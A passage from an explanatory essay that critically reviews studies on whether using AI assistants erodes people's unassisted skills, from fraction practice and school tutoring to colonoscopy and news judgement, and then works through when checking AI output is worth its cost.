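| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all, the team dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but this was easy to pass with an AI supplying the answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. People who were bad at fractions were mostly removed from the control group but kept in the AI group, which would create a gap even if the AI had no effect.

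In the worst case, dropping participants explains the whole result. If the team had kept everyone, and the people it dropped had solved none of the test problems, the averages would have been about 55 per cent with AI and 54 per cent without. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that 17 points is not a reliable estimate of the effect.

Liu and colleagues point out this problem and corrected it in their second experiment. All 667 participants first did three easy fraction problems without AI, and the team dropped those who solved none. This rule and the attention check removed similar shares of the two groups, 11.7 per cent of the AI group and 12.9 per cent of the control group. The control group also got a sidebar this time, with worked solutions to the three easy problems. It disappeared before the test, so the screen changed for both groups.

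The gap shrank to six points (d = 0.20) but remained statistically significant. The same worst-case calculation now gives 63 per cent against 67. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the AI group solved 78 per cent of the test and the control group solved 85 per cent. The overall difference in skipping, 10 per cent against 7, could easily be due to chance.

I would still not treat six points as settled, because the two groups received different advice.

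Only the control group's instructions encouraged participants to use pen and paper and to take their time. Someone who already has a pen out can more easily solve a test problem like (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4). Another test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice, so part of the control group's advantage may be familiarity with that problem.

The reading experiment used paired texts from practice material for the SAT, the American university entrance test. Participants had to say how the author of one text would respond to the other. After five practice questions with or without GPT-5, they answered three alone. Those who had practised with GPT-5 scored 13 points lower, and this time the difference in skipping was significant too. The team counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. The analysis included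 168 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but finding a loss in reading as well as arithmetic makes it less likely that the effect is specific to fractions.

### Asking for answers or for hints

At the end of the second fraction experiment, Liu's team asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Solved in the test | Change since the pretest | Skipped in the test |
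|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 points | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | +11 points | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | +1 point | 7% |

The loss is concentrated among people who asked for answers. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, which suggests but does not establish that hints protect people.

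But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. The 37 people who ignored it scored 89 per cent, while the control group scored 77. Both groups practised without AI, so it can't have caused that difference. More likely, people who turn down answers are better at fractions or more determined. Those who asked for hints may differ from those who asked for answers in the same way. The groups did about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems can't measure either quality well.

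The pretest problems took one step each, but two of the three test problems took more, so the 11-point fall among answer-seekers doesn't show that they forgot how to do fractions. The control group had practised on harder problems and its scores stayed level, while the answer-seekers had mostly watched an AI solve those problems.

### A school trial with two chatbots

Bastani and colleagues assigned nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 to different kinds of help, in a trial that ran in about 50 classes in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam. Each exam problem resembled one of the practice problems, and marks from both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

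The team randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions: practising with their books and notes; using GPT Base, a plain chatbot with instructions to help the student solve the problem; or using GPT Tutor, the same model with much longer instructions. Teachers supplied the correct solution and a list of common mistakes for every problem. GPT Tutor had to ask what the student had tried, give as small a hint as possible, and never provide the full solution. In one exercise, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student had made no progress, GPT Tutor was to begin by asking what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

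| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent, a drop of about five points out of 100. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but barely changed exam scores. Its effect was −0.4 points, and the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about two points.

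The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the plain chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time when asked ten times for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems. Students might therefore have learned faulty methods from it, but there was no reliable sign that its reasoning errors in practice hurt them on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch. Students seem to have been copying its answers, and their most common message was "What is the answer?"

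A more accurate model would not have cured that. Liu's GPT-5 had the correct solution to every problem, and people still did worse afterwards.

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, so the trial can't prove which difference prevented the loss. The evidence of copying makes the withholding the more likely cause.

Students misjudged how the chatbots had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. A course survey asking students whether the chatbot helped them learn would not have detected the loss.

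### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin tested 52 adults with a professional reason to learn, mostly junior software engineers. The participants wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks. Half of them had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says the participants knew about the quiz in advance.

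The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the control group 67 per cent (InfoQ, 2026). AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, although 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill people need to check AI-written code. People without AI had to fix more errors while coding, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

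With 26 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, and small trials that reach statistical significance tend to overstate the effect's size. The 17-point figure is therefore rough, though the effect is in the same direction as in the other experiments.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
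|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

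The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, much like the control group, while the 12 in the first three averaged about 33 per cent. On the recordings, the two people who scored 86 per cent looked almost the same as those who had the AI write everything, except that they then asked about the code. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only two people.

These patterns have the same weakness as Liu's comparison of hints and answers. Someone who is struggling is more likely to keep pasting error messages into a chat window, and would probably have done badly on the quiz anyway. To find out whether asking follow-up questions preserves learning, a researcher would have to randomly assign some people to ask them.

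### Three explanations for the lower scores

The simplest explanation for why people do worse after AI is taken away is that they missed practice. People who copy an answer don't work through the problem, so they learn less from it. If this explanation is right, they would still be behind a week later, and paying them to try harder wouldn't help much.

People may also have become less persistent, giving up sooner on problems they could solve with some effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work through difficulties alone don't find out what they are capable of, so they have less reason to keep going.

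The drop may instead be a contrast effect. After ten minutes of instant answers, ordinary work feels slow and annoying, especially if the help is removed without warning. Liu's team describes a similar effect, in which AI shifts people's sense of how long a task should take. If this feeling passes by the next morning, a test taken right after the AI is removed would exaggerate the harm.

Skipped problems explain at most about half of the AI group's lower scores in the fraction experiments. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 9 percentage points more of the test problems and solved 17 points fewer. In the second, it skipped 3 points more and solved 6 points fewer. The AI group also solved a smaller share of the problems it attempted, about 71 per cent against 83 in the first experiment and 79 against 83 in the second. This is consistent with the AI group having had less practice,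 though some people may have attempted problems without trying very hard.

A contrast effect is harder to rule out in Liu's results. Participants knew from the instructions that they would have to do some problems without ChatGPT, but not which ones. The control group also lost a sidebar, but losing three worked examples they had already seen was a much smaller loss than losing a tool that answers every question. Participants' pay did not depend on their test performance, so a mildly irritated participant had little reason to persevere.

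This explanation fits the school trial less well. Exam marks counted towards grades, and after the first session students knew they wouldn't have the chatbot for the exam. Students with GPT Tutor lost access at the same time as the other students who had used AI, but still did as well as the control group. Missed practice is the most plausible explanation for the school trial, and also for the programmers' results, since they expected a quiz.

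An experimenter could distinguish between the explanations by changing the study design. The table shows the result to expect for each explanation if it were the only one that applied.

| Change to the experiment | Missed practice | Less persistence | Contrast effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test people again a week later | Gap remains | Gap may remain | Gap disappears |
| Announce exactly when the AI will go | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |
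| Pay for each correct test answer | Gap mostly remains | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks |
| Have everyone practise fractions alone, then give one group AI for an unrelated task before the fractions test | No gap | Gap | Gap |

The unrelated task is the clearest way to isolate the effect of practice, because both groups would have practiced the same amount. If a gap still appeared, a second test a week later would help show whether it was only a temporary contrast effect.

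In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) have undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay in supervised sessions, with or without ordinary AI tools. The students then take tests without AI, once immediately and once a week later. If the two groups' scores still differ after a week, irritation at losing the AI can't explain the difference. A narrower gap is harder to interpret, because students who learned more at first also have more to forget.

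### When AI tutoring improves unassisted results

In some trials, learners do better after using AI. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people working in four areas of mathematics received help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Learning gains averaged 17 per cent with ChatGPT's help and 1.85 per cent with no help. Gains were somewhat higher with ChatGPT's help than with the tutors' help, but the difference could have been due to chance.

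In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025) tested interactive homework with GPT-4 and also reported gains. They reasoned that homework helps most when it includes feedback and follow-up questions.

In these trials, the researchers set up the AI to teach. Liu's participants and the students with GPT Base could choose how to use it, and most of them asked for answers. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the evidence, also links harm to critical thinking with general-purpose chatbots when students use them without scaffolding, meaning structured support for doing the work themselves. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* makes a similar case for AI mentoring in which the AI may not give answers, though its evidence concerns how well students managed their own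 learning rather than how they performed on an unassisted test.

AI may not need to withhold the answer for people to learn. In the mathematics experiment, ChatGPT's help included worked solutions, and people still learned from them. The two programmers with the highest quiz scores had the AI write their code before they asked about it. All of these learners had an explanation and some reason to follow it.

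The results depend as much on the comparison group as on the design of the tutor. In the mathematics experiment, the people without AI or a human tutor had no help and barely improved, so almost any decent explanation should produce better results. In the Turkish school, the control group had a textbook and their own notes, and the students who had used GPT Tutor did only as well as they did.

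## Following skill over weeks, months and years of AI use

In Liu's second fraction experiment, people who had practised with a chatbot for about ten minutes solved six percentage points fewer problems without it. The loss is unlikely to keep growing at that rate. Over a year of daily use, it might increase as missed practice adds up, level off, or disappear after a night's sleep. To find out, researchers have to follow people for much longer, and they can rarely control who uses AI over such periods. The most informative long-term studies therefore rely on comparisons in existing records.

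### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, examined 3.2 million attempts made between 2015 and 2025 at problems on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there.

The researchers had no record of who used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but for a graph problem in ALEKS they must read a plot and manipulate it on the screen, so there is no text to paste. If students had generally become quicker at mathematics, or if ALEKS had changed its courses, the time spent on both kinds of problem should have changed.

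For each topic and each quarter of the year, the team estimated

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (word problem) × (quarters since ChatGPT's release).

The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter effect accounts for anything that speeds up or slows down every topic at once. β is the change per quarter in the time students spent on word problems compared with graph problems. Among college students β was −0.0284, which over eleven quarters multiplies that relative time by e^(11 × −0.0284), or about 0.73, a fall of 27 per cent.

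High school students spent 31 per cent less time on word problems, and middle school students spent 9 per cent less. There was no change among fifth-graders, who probably have less freedom to use chatbots. Before ChatGPT appeared, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems compared with graph problems, so the fall does not continue an earlier trend.

Students who spend less time may not learn less, so the team measured learning with the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Students typically take it once, practise on the platform and take it again, some at a supervised test centre and others at home. The software normally adapts its questions to the student, so the team analysed only the randomly assigned questions from the second attempt.

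| Change over eleven quarters, word problems compared with graph problems | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | No change | −11.6% |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% | +85% |

A 25 per cent fall in the odds is smaller than it sounds. If 60 per cent of students would otherwise have solved a word problem, about 53 per cent now do.

The supervised test makes it hard to argue that students had simply become more efficient, because they would then have been faster under supervision too. Rismanchian and colleagues also argue that only AI can explain why scores fell under supervision and rose without it. That claim is too strong, because the two changes could have different causes. Students who use a chatbot during an unsupervised test will score higher whatever they learned beforehand, so the rise shows little about how they practised. Practising with AI is only one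 possible explanation for the fall under supervision. Another is that the pandemic's school closures had harmed the reading of students who started college in these years. Word problems involve more reading than graph problems, so these students would do worse on them at a test centre but could still get them right at home with a chatbot.

The fall under supervision is also the study's least certain estimate. It comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, an average of fewer than five answers per question per quarter. The margin of error runs from a 2 per cent to a 44 per cent fall in the odds. When the team modelled the change as a single drop after ChatGPT's release instead of a steady decline, the estimate shrank to 18 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

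The team also did not follow individual students. New students arrived every quarter, so the gap could have widened because more of them were using AI, even if no individual's loss grew. The ALEKS data are evidence that something similar to what Bastani and colleagues found in their school trial may be happening outside experiments, on a large scale. The data also concern people who were still learning the material. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison will be difficult to repeat, because newer AI systems can read images and operate a web browser, so students can hand over graph problems as well.

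### Endoscopists who already had the skill

Researchers can look for deskilling among doctors who perform colonoscopies because many of them learned the procedure without AI. These doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Hospitals already record how often each doctor finds adenomas.

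Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known study in 2025, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after they began using it. According to the HMP Global Learning Network, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The fall was six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If AI use caused the fall, these doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

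Sánchez points out that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of an existing trend, a change in the patients or the time of year. The fall remained after Budzyń's team adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The team also stressed the limits of an observational study, according to a media release on Scimex, and The Decoder notes that the study involved only one AI system.

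*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025. The researchers analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

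| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Detection by the experienced Norwegians hardly changed. The inexperienced ones improved with AI but did not keep the improvement. As a group they appeared to keep more than half of it, because the better detectors did a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. Three of the seven, all of whom had found fewer polyps than average from the start, performed 25 or fewer in that phase. Even if all seven had kept exactly the rates they had before AI, the group's figure would have risen to about 36 per cent. The team's statistical model, which allows for differences between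 doctors, showed practically no change (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). If the weaker detectors had done a larger share instead, the group's figure would have fallen, which would have looked like deskilling.

The Norwegian trial weakens the case for deskilling but does not settle it. For experienced endoscopists, the margin of error still allows a fall in detection from 28 to about 23 per cent. AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and Sánchez describes an earlier trial in which much of the benefit of AI came from detecting small adenomas. If doctors lost the habit of looking for small growths, the Norwegian results would not show it.

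The Norwegian study also had no control group, which matters most for the inexperienced doctors. Their colonoscopies in the first and last phases were, on average, about 17 months apart. Doctors at that stage might be expected to improve in that time, so unchanged detection could mean that AI kept them from learning.

Other colonoscopy studies report gains. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes results from Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, though the study used past records from only six endoscopists. The Polish result is therefore a reason to keep measuring detection without AI, but a hospital shouldn't assume that its doctors' unassisted detection rate will fall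 by six percentage points after they start using AI.

Even if the Polish fall in detection was real, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of a possible "negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". A doctor who is used to having AI mark suspicious spots may search less carefully when it is off, and could correct that within a week if someone told her about it. The detection rate can't show whether doctors searched less carefully or had lost the ability to recognise a flat adenoma, which would take retraining to restore.

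### A month of judging news with a chatbot

Unlike the ALEKS team, researchers at the MIT Media Lab were able to test the same people several times. For *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) recruited 105 people online for three sessions over four weeks. They analysed data from the 67 who completed every session and passed the attention checks.

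In each session, participants saw four news items, each a headline with a picture, and judged whether they were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they had discussed. The team had removed the items the chatbot got wrong in a trial run, so participants could improve just by agreeing with it.

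At the end of the last session, participants were 15.3 points less accurate on new items than at the end of the first. They had already used the chatbot that day when they took the first of these tests, so MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* is wrong to describe this as a fall from before the study started. Accuracy at the start of each session, two weeks after participants had last used the chatbot, is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a margin of error from a 15.3-point loss to a 1.7-point gain. People may have got slightly worse, but the data are also consistent with no change.

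The study had no comparison group, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't know how people would have done after a month of judging news without a chatbot. Participants might have got bored, since the unassisted test came at the end of a 40-minute session and by week 4 they were doing the whole routine for the third time for a flat fee. The team mentions fatigue as a possible cause. The items may also have differed in difficulty, because there were only 49 across the three sessions. Each participant judged at most four new items per unassisted test, so a fall of 15 points amounts to about 0.6 of an item per person.

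Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If participants had only become more willing to call items real, they would have got more of the real ones right. They seem instead to have become worse at telling real from fake, at least when they were tired and had just talked with an AI that did it for them.

The study does show fairly clearly that participants didn't learn from the chatbot. In every session it explained why particular items were real or fake, but a month later participants were no better at judging new ones. Based on written comments, the team placed 18 of the 67 in a group who had come to believe that the AI was teaching them. These groups are rough, however. The paper uses the same comments from one participant to illustrate both "growing skeptics" and "dependency developers".

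MIT News and the MIT Media Lab's summary, *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, both recommend chatbots that ask questions over chatbots that give answers. The experiments on hints and tutoring make that advice plausible, but this study adds little support for it. Guiding questions correlated with better unassisted judgement of fake items afterwards (r = 0.29, p = 0.047), but the team tested so many features of the conversations for correlations with accuracy that a few results this strong would appear by chance. The same questions correlated more strongly with accuracy before the chatbot had said anything (r = 0.46), so people who were already good at spotting fakes may have had conversations that drew out more questions.

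### Brain activity, surveys and recollections

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, also at the MIT Media Lab, recorded students' brain activity as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, saying that students with AI showed less activity in networks linked to creativity and cognitive control, remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it. Brain activity would be expected to fall when a tool does part of the work, as it would with a calculator. The lower activity therefore does not by itself show that ChatGPT damages the brain, although news coverage often presented it as evidence of this.

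The study ran for four months, but only a small part of it bears on lasting effects. Of 54 participants, 18 returned for a final session in which AI users wrote without AI and people who had written unaided wrote with it. Two groups that size could reliably reveal only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations. The people who had written unaided from the start had also had three sessions to get used to it, while the AI users were writing unaided for the first time in the study. That difference in familiarity could produce different brain activity even if ChatGPT had done no harm. The AI users' poor memory of their own essays is the more useful finding for a teacher, because students need to recall their arguments to defend them.

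Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. Students who said they used AI more also reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand what they were studying. The link was strongest for reflection, which was 0.66 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in AI use. Experience with AI did not protect students from this pattern, and those most confident with computers were more prone to it.

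The paper suggests a "cognitive debt cycle" in which AI use weakens intellectual habits and weaker habits lead to more AI use. But the students answered the survey only once, so it didn't measure change. Students who never much liked puzzling over a problem may simply use AI more. The team set up their statistical model with AI use influencing reflection because that was their hypothesis, and they say they are reporting associations, not causes.

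Every variable also came from the students' own answers, and students may not report their AI use accurately. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

Interviews can describe in more detail how a habit develops, though they have the same weakness. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American research university for an hour each. All but one used language models. Students said the tools degraded their writing, thinking and skills, but they kept using them. They developed routines to limit the damage, such as verifying output or keeping certain tasks for themselves, and justified the remaining risk with reasons such as the fear of falling behind colleagues. When the AI failed them again,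 they repeated this process.

Each student was interviewed only once, so the students were judging their own decline from memory. The participants in Bastani's school trial and Rani's month-long study misjudged how much they were learning, and graduate students may be no better at noticing what they have forgotten. They may also overestimate their decline, since someone who has read that AI makes people stupid may blame it for an ordinary bad week. For a supervisor, the interviews are mainly evidence that a student can worry about losing a skill and still keep using AI, so telling her about the risk isn't enough.

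### Designing a study that could settle it

None of this evidence establishes that skill keeps declining as AI use continues. A study could test this by randomly assigning people to use AI or not, but a year-long ban would be hard to enforce, given the trouble Shen and Tamkin had keeping participants from using AI in their pilots. It would be easier to let everyone use AI as they like and randomly assign some classes to regular practice without it. This would measure the loss and also test a remedy similar to the periods of manual control that Bainbridge suggested for plant operators.

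To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, such a trial would need about 400 students per group if the researchers assigned students individually. Assigning whole classes would take more students because classmates' scores are correlated, which is also why the doctoral student's 1,900 pupils gave her less information than she thought. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' scores, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, to about 1,360 per group. If the same proportion dropped out or failed the checks as in Rani's study (38 of 105), the researchers would have to start with more than 2,100 per group.

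The students would take the same kind of unassisted test at the start, every few months after that, and again several weeks after they stopped using AI. A gap that widens from test to test would mean that losses accumulate, while one that closes in the last test would suggest that the effect is temporary. According to Choudhuri and colleagues, Barcaui carried out one step of this design and found that undergraduates who had studied with unrestricted ChatGPT did substantially worse on tests weeks later. The researchers should randomly assign the version of the test each student takes on each occasion, so that a harder version isn't mistaken for a decline in skill, as may have happened in the news study. It would also be better to test a different random third of the students each time, because taking every test could give students enough practice to preserve the skill.

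Each test should include both a problem to solve and a piece of AI output with planted errors to correct, because the two abilities may not decline together. After a year of AI use, the doctoral student might be unable to write the code for a clustered model. That loss would be tolerable if she could still see at once that pupils in the same school are not independent. But she might also solve every textbook problem and approve a faulty analysis because it looks finished, which a test of problem-solving alone would not detect.

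## Deciding which AI outputs to check, and making checks cheap

Even people who have kept the skill to find errors don't have time to check everything an AI writes. Viana and colleagues concluded from their interviews that AI saves time only if prompting it, checking its output and fixing that output take less effort than the old way of working. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 per cent of participants said they always verified a language model's answers, 51 per cent said it depended on the situation, and 11 per cent said they never did. Some of those who checked selectively decided by whether an answer seemed strange, which won't catch an error that looks normal.

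### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

p × H × d > C.

Here p is the probability that the output contains an error, H is the harm if nobody catches it, d is the chance that the check catches it, and C is the effort the check takes. H and C have to be in the same unit, and working time is usually the easiest.

The best guide to p is the same tool's record on the same kind of task. A user who counts the errors she finds should also allow for those she misses. If she finds three errors in 100 answers and her checks catch about 60 per cent of errors, the true rate is about five in 100.

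H includes the time needed to correct the error and the damage it does before then. If she can't estimate H, she can calculate the break-even harm, C/(p × d), and judge whether an error would do more harm than that.

Planted errors give an estimate of d, which varies a great deal between checks. C should include the time she spends on false alarms.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the doctoral student's analysis contains a mistake that would set her back 60 working days if her examiners found it. Half a day with her methods textbook would catch 80 per cent of such mistakes, so the check would save her an average of 0.1 × 60 × 0.8 = 4.8 days. Running the code again would only reproduce the same table, so d, the chance of catching a mistake, is practically zero and the rerun isn't worth even the two minutes it takes.

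The rule leaves out one benefit of checking, which is practice. Someone who follows it strictly will check less as her tools improve, and may end up, as Gan and Gan describe, with too little skill left when a tool fails.

### Forty references

Suppose the student asks an AI for 40 references and each has a 2 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 per cent. Suppose also that looking up a reference takes three minutes, that this catches 95 per cent of false ones, and that she loses ten hours for each false reference left in the thesis.

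| | No check | Random sample of ten | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking time | 0 | 30 min | 2 h |
| Expected false references left | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Chance that at least one is left | 55% | 46% | 4% |
| Expected harm plus checking time | 8.0 h | 6.6 h | 2.4 h |

Each check saves her an average of 0.02 × 600 × 0.95 = 11.4 minutes and takes three. The references are all alike, so if one is worth checking, all of them are. If she would lose less than about two hours and 40 minutes to a false reference, she should check none.

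Checking only part of the list is even less worthwhile if a single fake is enough to make an examiner distrust all of it. With perfect checking, the first ten checks would lower the chance that a fake remains by 10 percentage points, and the last ten by 18.

A sample is more useful for finding out whether a tool is unreliable. If 30 per cent of the references were false, a sample of ten would include at least one 97 per cent of the time, and she would then know to check the rest. If only 2 per cent were false, the sample would include none 82 per cent of the time. Finding none in ten shouldn't reassure her much, because that result is compatible with an error rate as high as 26 per cent.

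Gogovi (2026), in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, describes teaching students to match their checking to the tool and the task. Students check every reference that a chatbot produces from memory, where Gogovi cites error rates of 30 to 50 per cent. When a tool such as Elicit extracts information from papers, they check a quarter of the extracted items, sampling from each part of the material. This is sensible advice, but Gogovi did not test the 25 per cent figure. Checking ten of 40 items could reveal a failing tool but would miss most of the rare errors. Many chatbots now search the web, so students also need to know how the AI produced a particular answer, which they can't tell from the product's name.

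### Confidence in the tool

In practice, people rely on their own impression of p. Lee and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described more than 900 times they had used generative AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, according to *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025).

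The survey doesn't support that headline, because it did not test anyone's skills or follow them over time. It is better evidence of how people choose what to check than of how well they choose, since it doesn't show that confident workers missed more errors. They reported less scrutiny particularly in routine and lower-stakes tasks, where, under the rule, less checking is needed. The workers also rated their own thinking from memory, and someone who trusted an answer may not remember having thought about it.

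Knowing where a tool fails should help people choose which outputs to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures improved error checking in three domains. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weaker and more mixed effects.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

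As a tool improves, people who check it find fewer errors and may start to look less carefully. Psychologists have studied this with visual search, in which people look for a target in an image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

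*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and become less willing to report a target. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, this happens even to trained radiologists and airport screeners.

People still miss fewer targets in total when there are fewer to find. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, they would miss 3.5 targets per 100 images when targets were common and 0.3 when they were rare. Targets were 50 times rarer in the second case, but missed targets were only about 12 times rarer. With a more accurate AI tool, people should likewise miss fewer errors in total, but that total will fall by a smaller factor than the tool's error rate.

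As language models make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones may also be harder to recognise, because the mistakes that disappear are probably the obvious ones. An earlier model might have invented a journal, while a later one might cite a real article for a claim that the article doesn't quite support.

Wolfe's percentages come from images and may not apply to text. The effect is probably strongest when a check depends on vigilance, such as reading through a draft for anything that looks wrong. A library catalogue gives a definite answer even if a fake seemed unlikely. The student should therefore look things up rather than read more attentively, especially when her tool makes few errors.

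Vigilance is difficult to restore. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies Wolfe's team tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets helped, but how often a target appeared mattered more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (known cases planted among the real ones) did not improve sensitivity over double screening. A supervisor could begin a long review with a short batch full of planted errors and immediately tell the reviewer which ones she missed, but this may not work better than adding a second reader.

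### When explanations help

Designers have often hoped that explanations would let people see when an AI is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on three tasks with about 100 people in each condition. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered law school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted phrases in the review or a short argument for the answer to the admission question.

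On the beer reviews, people working with the AI scored 89 per cent without explanations and 88 per cent with them. The AI alone scored 84 per cent and people alone scored 82 per cent, so the AI helped but its explanations added nothing. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception. Explaining the AI's answer there improved people's accuracy when the answer was wrong, and most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help.

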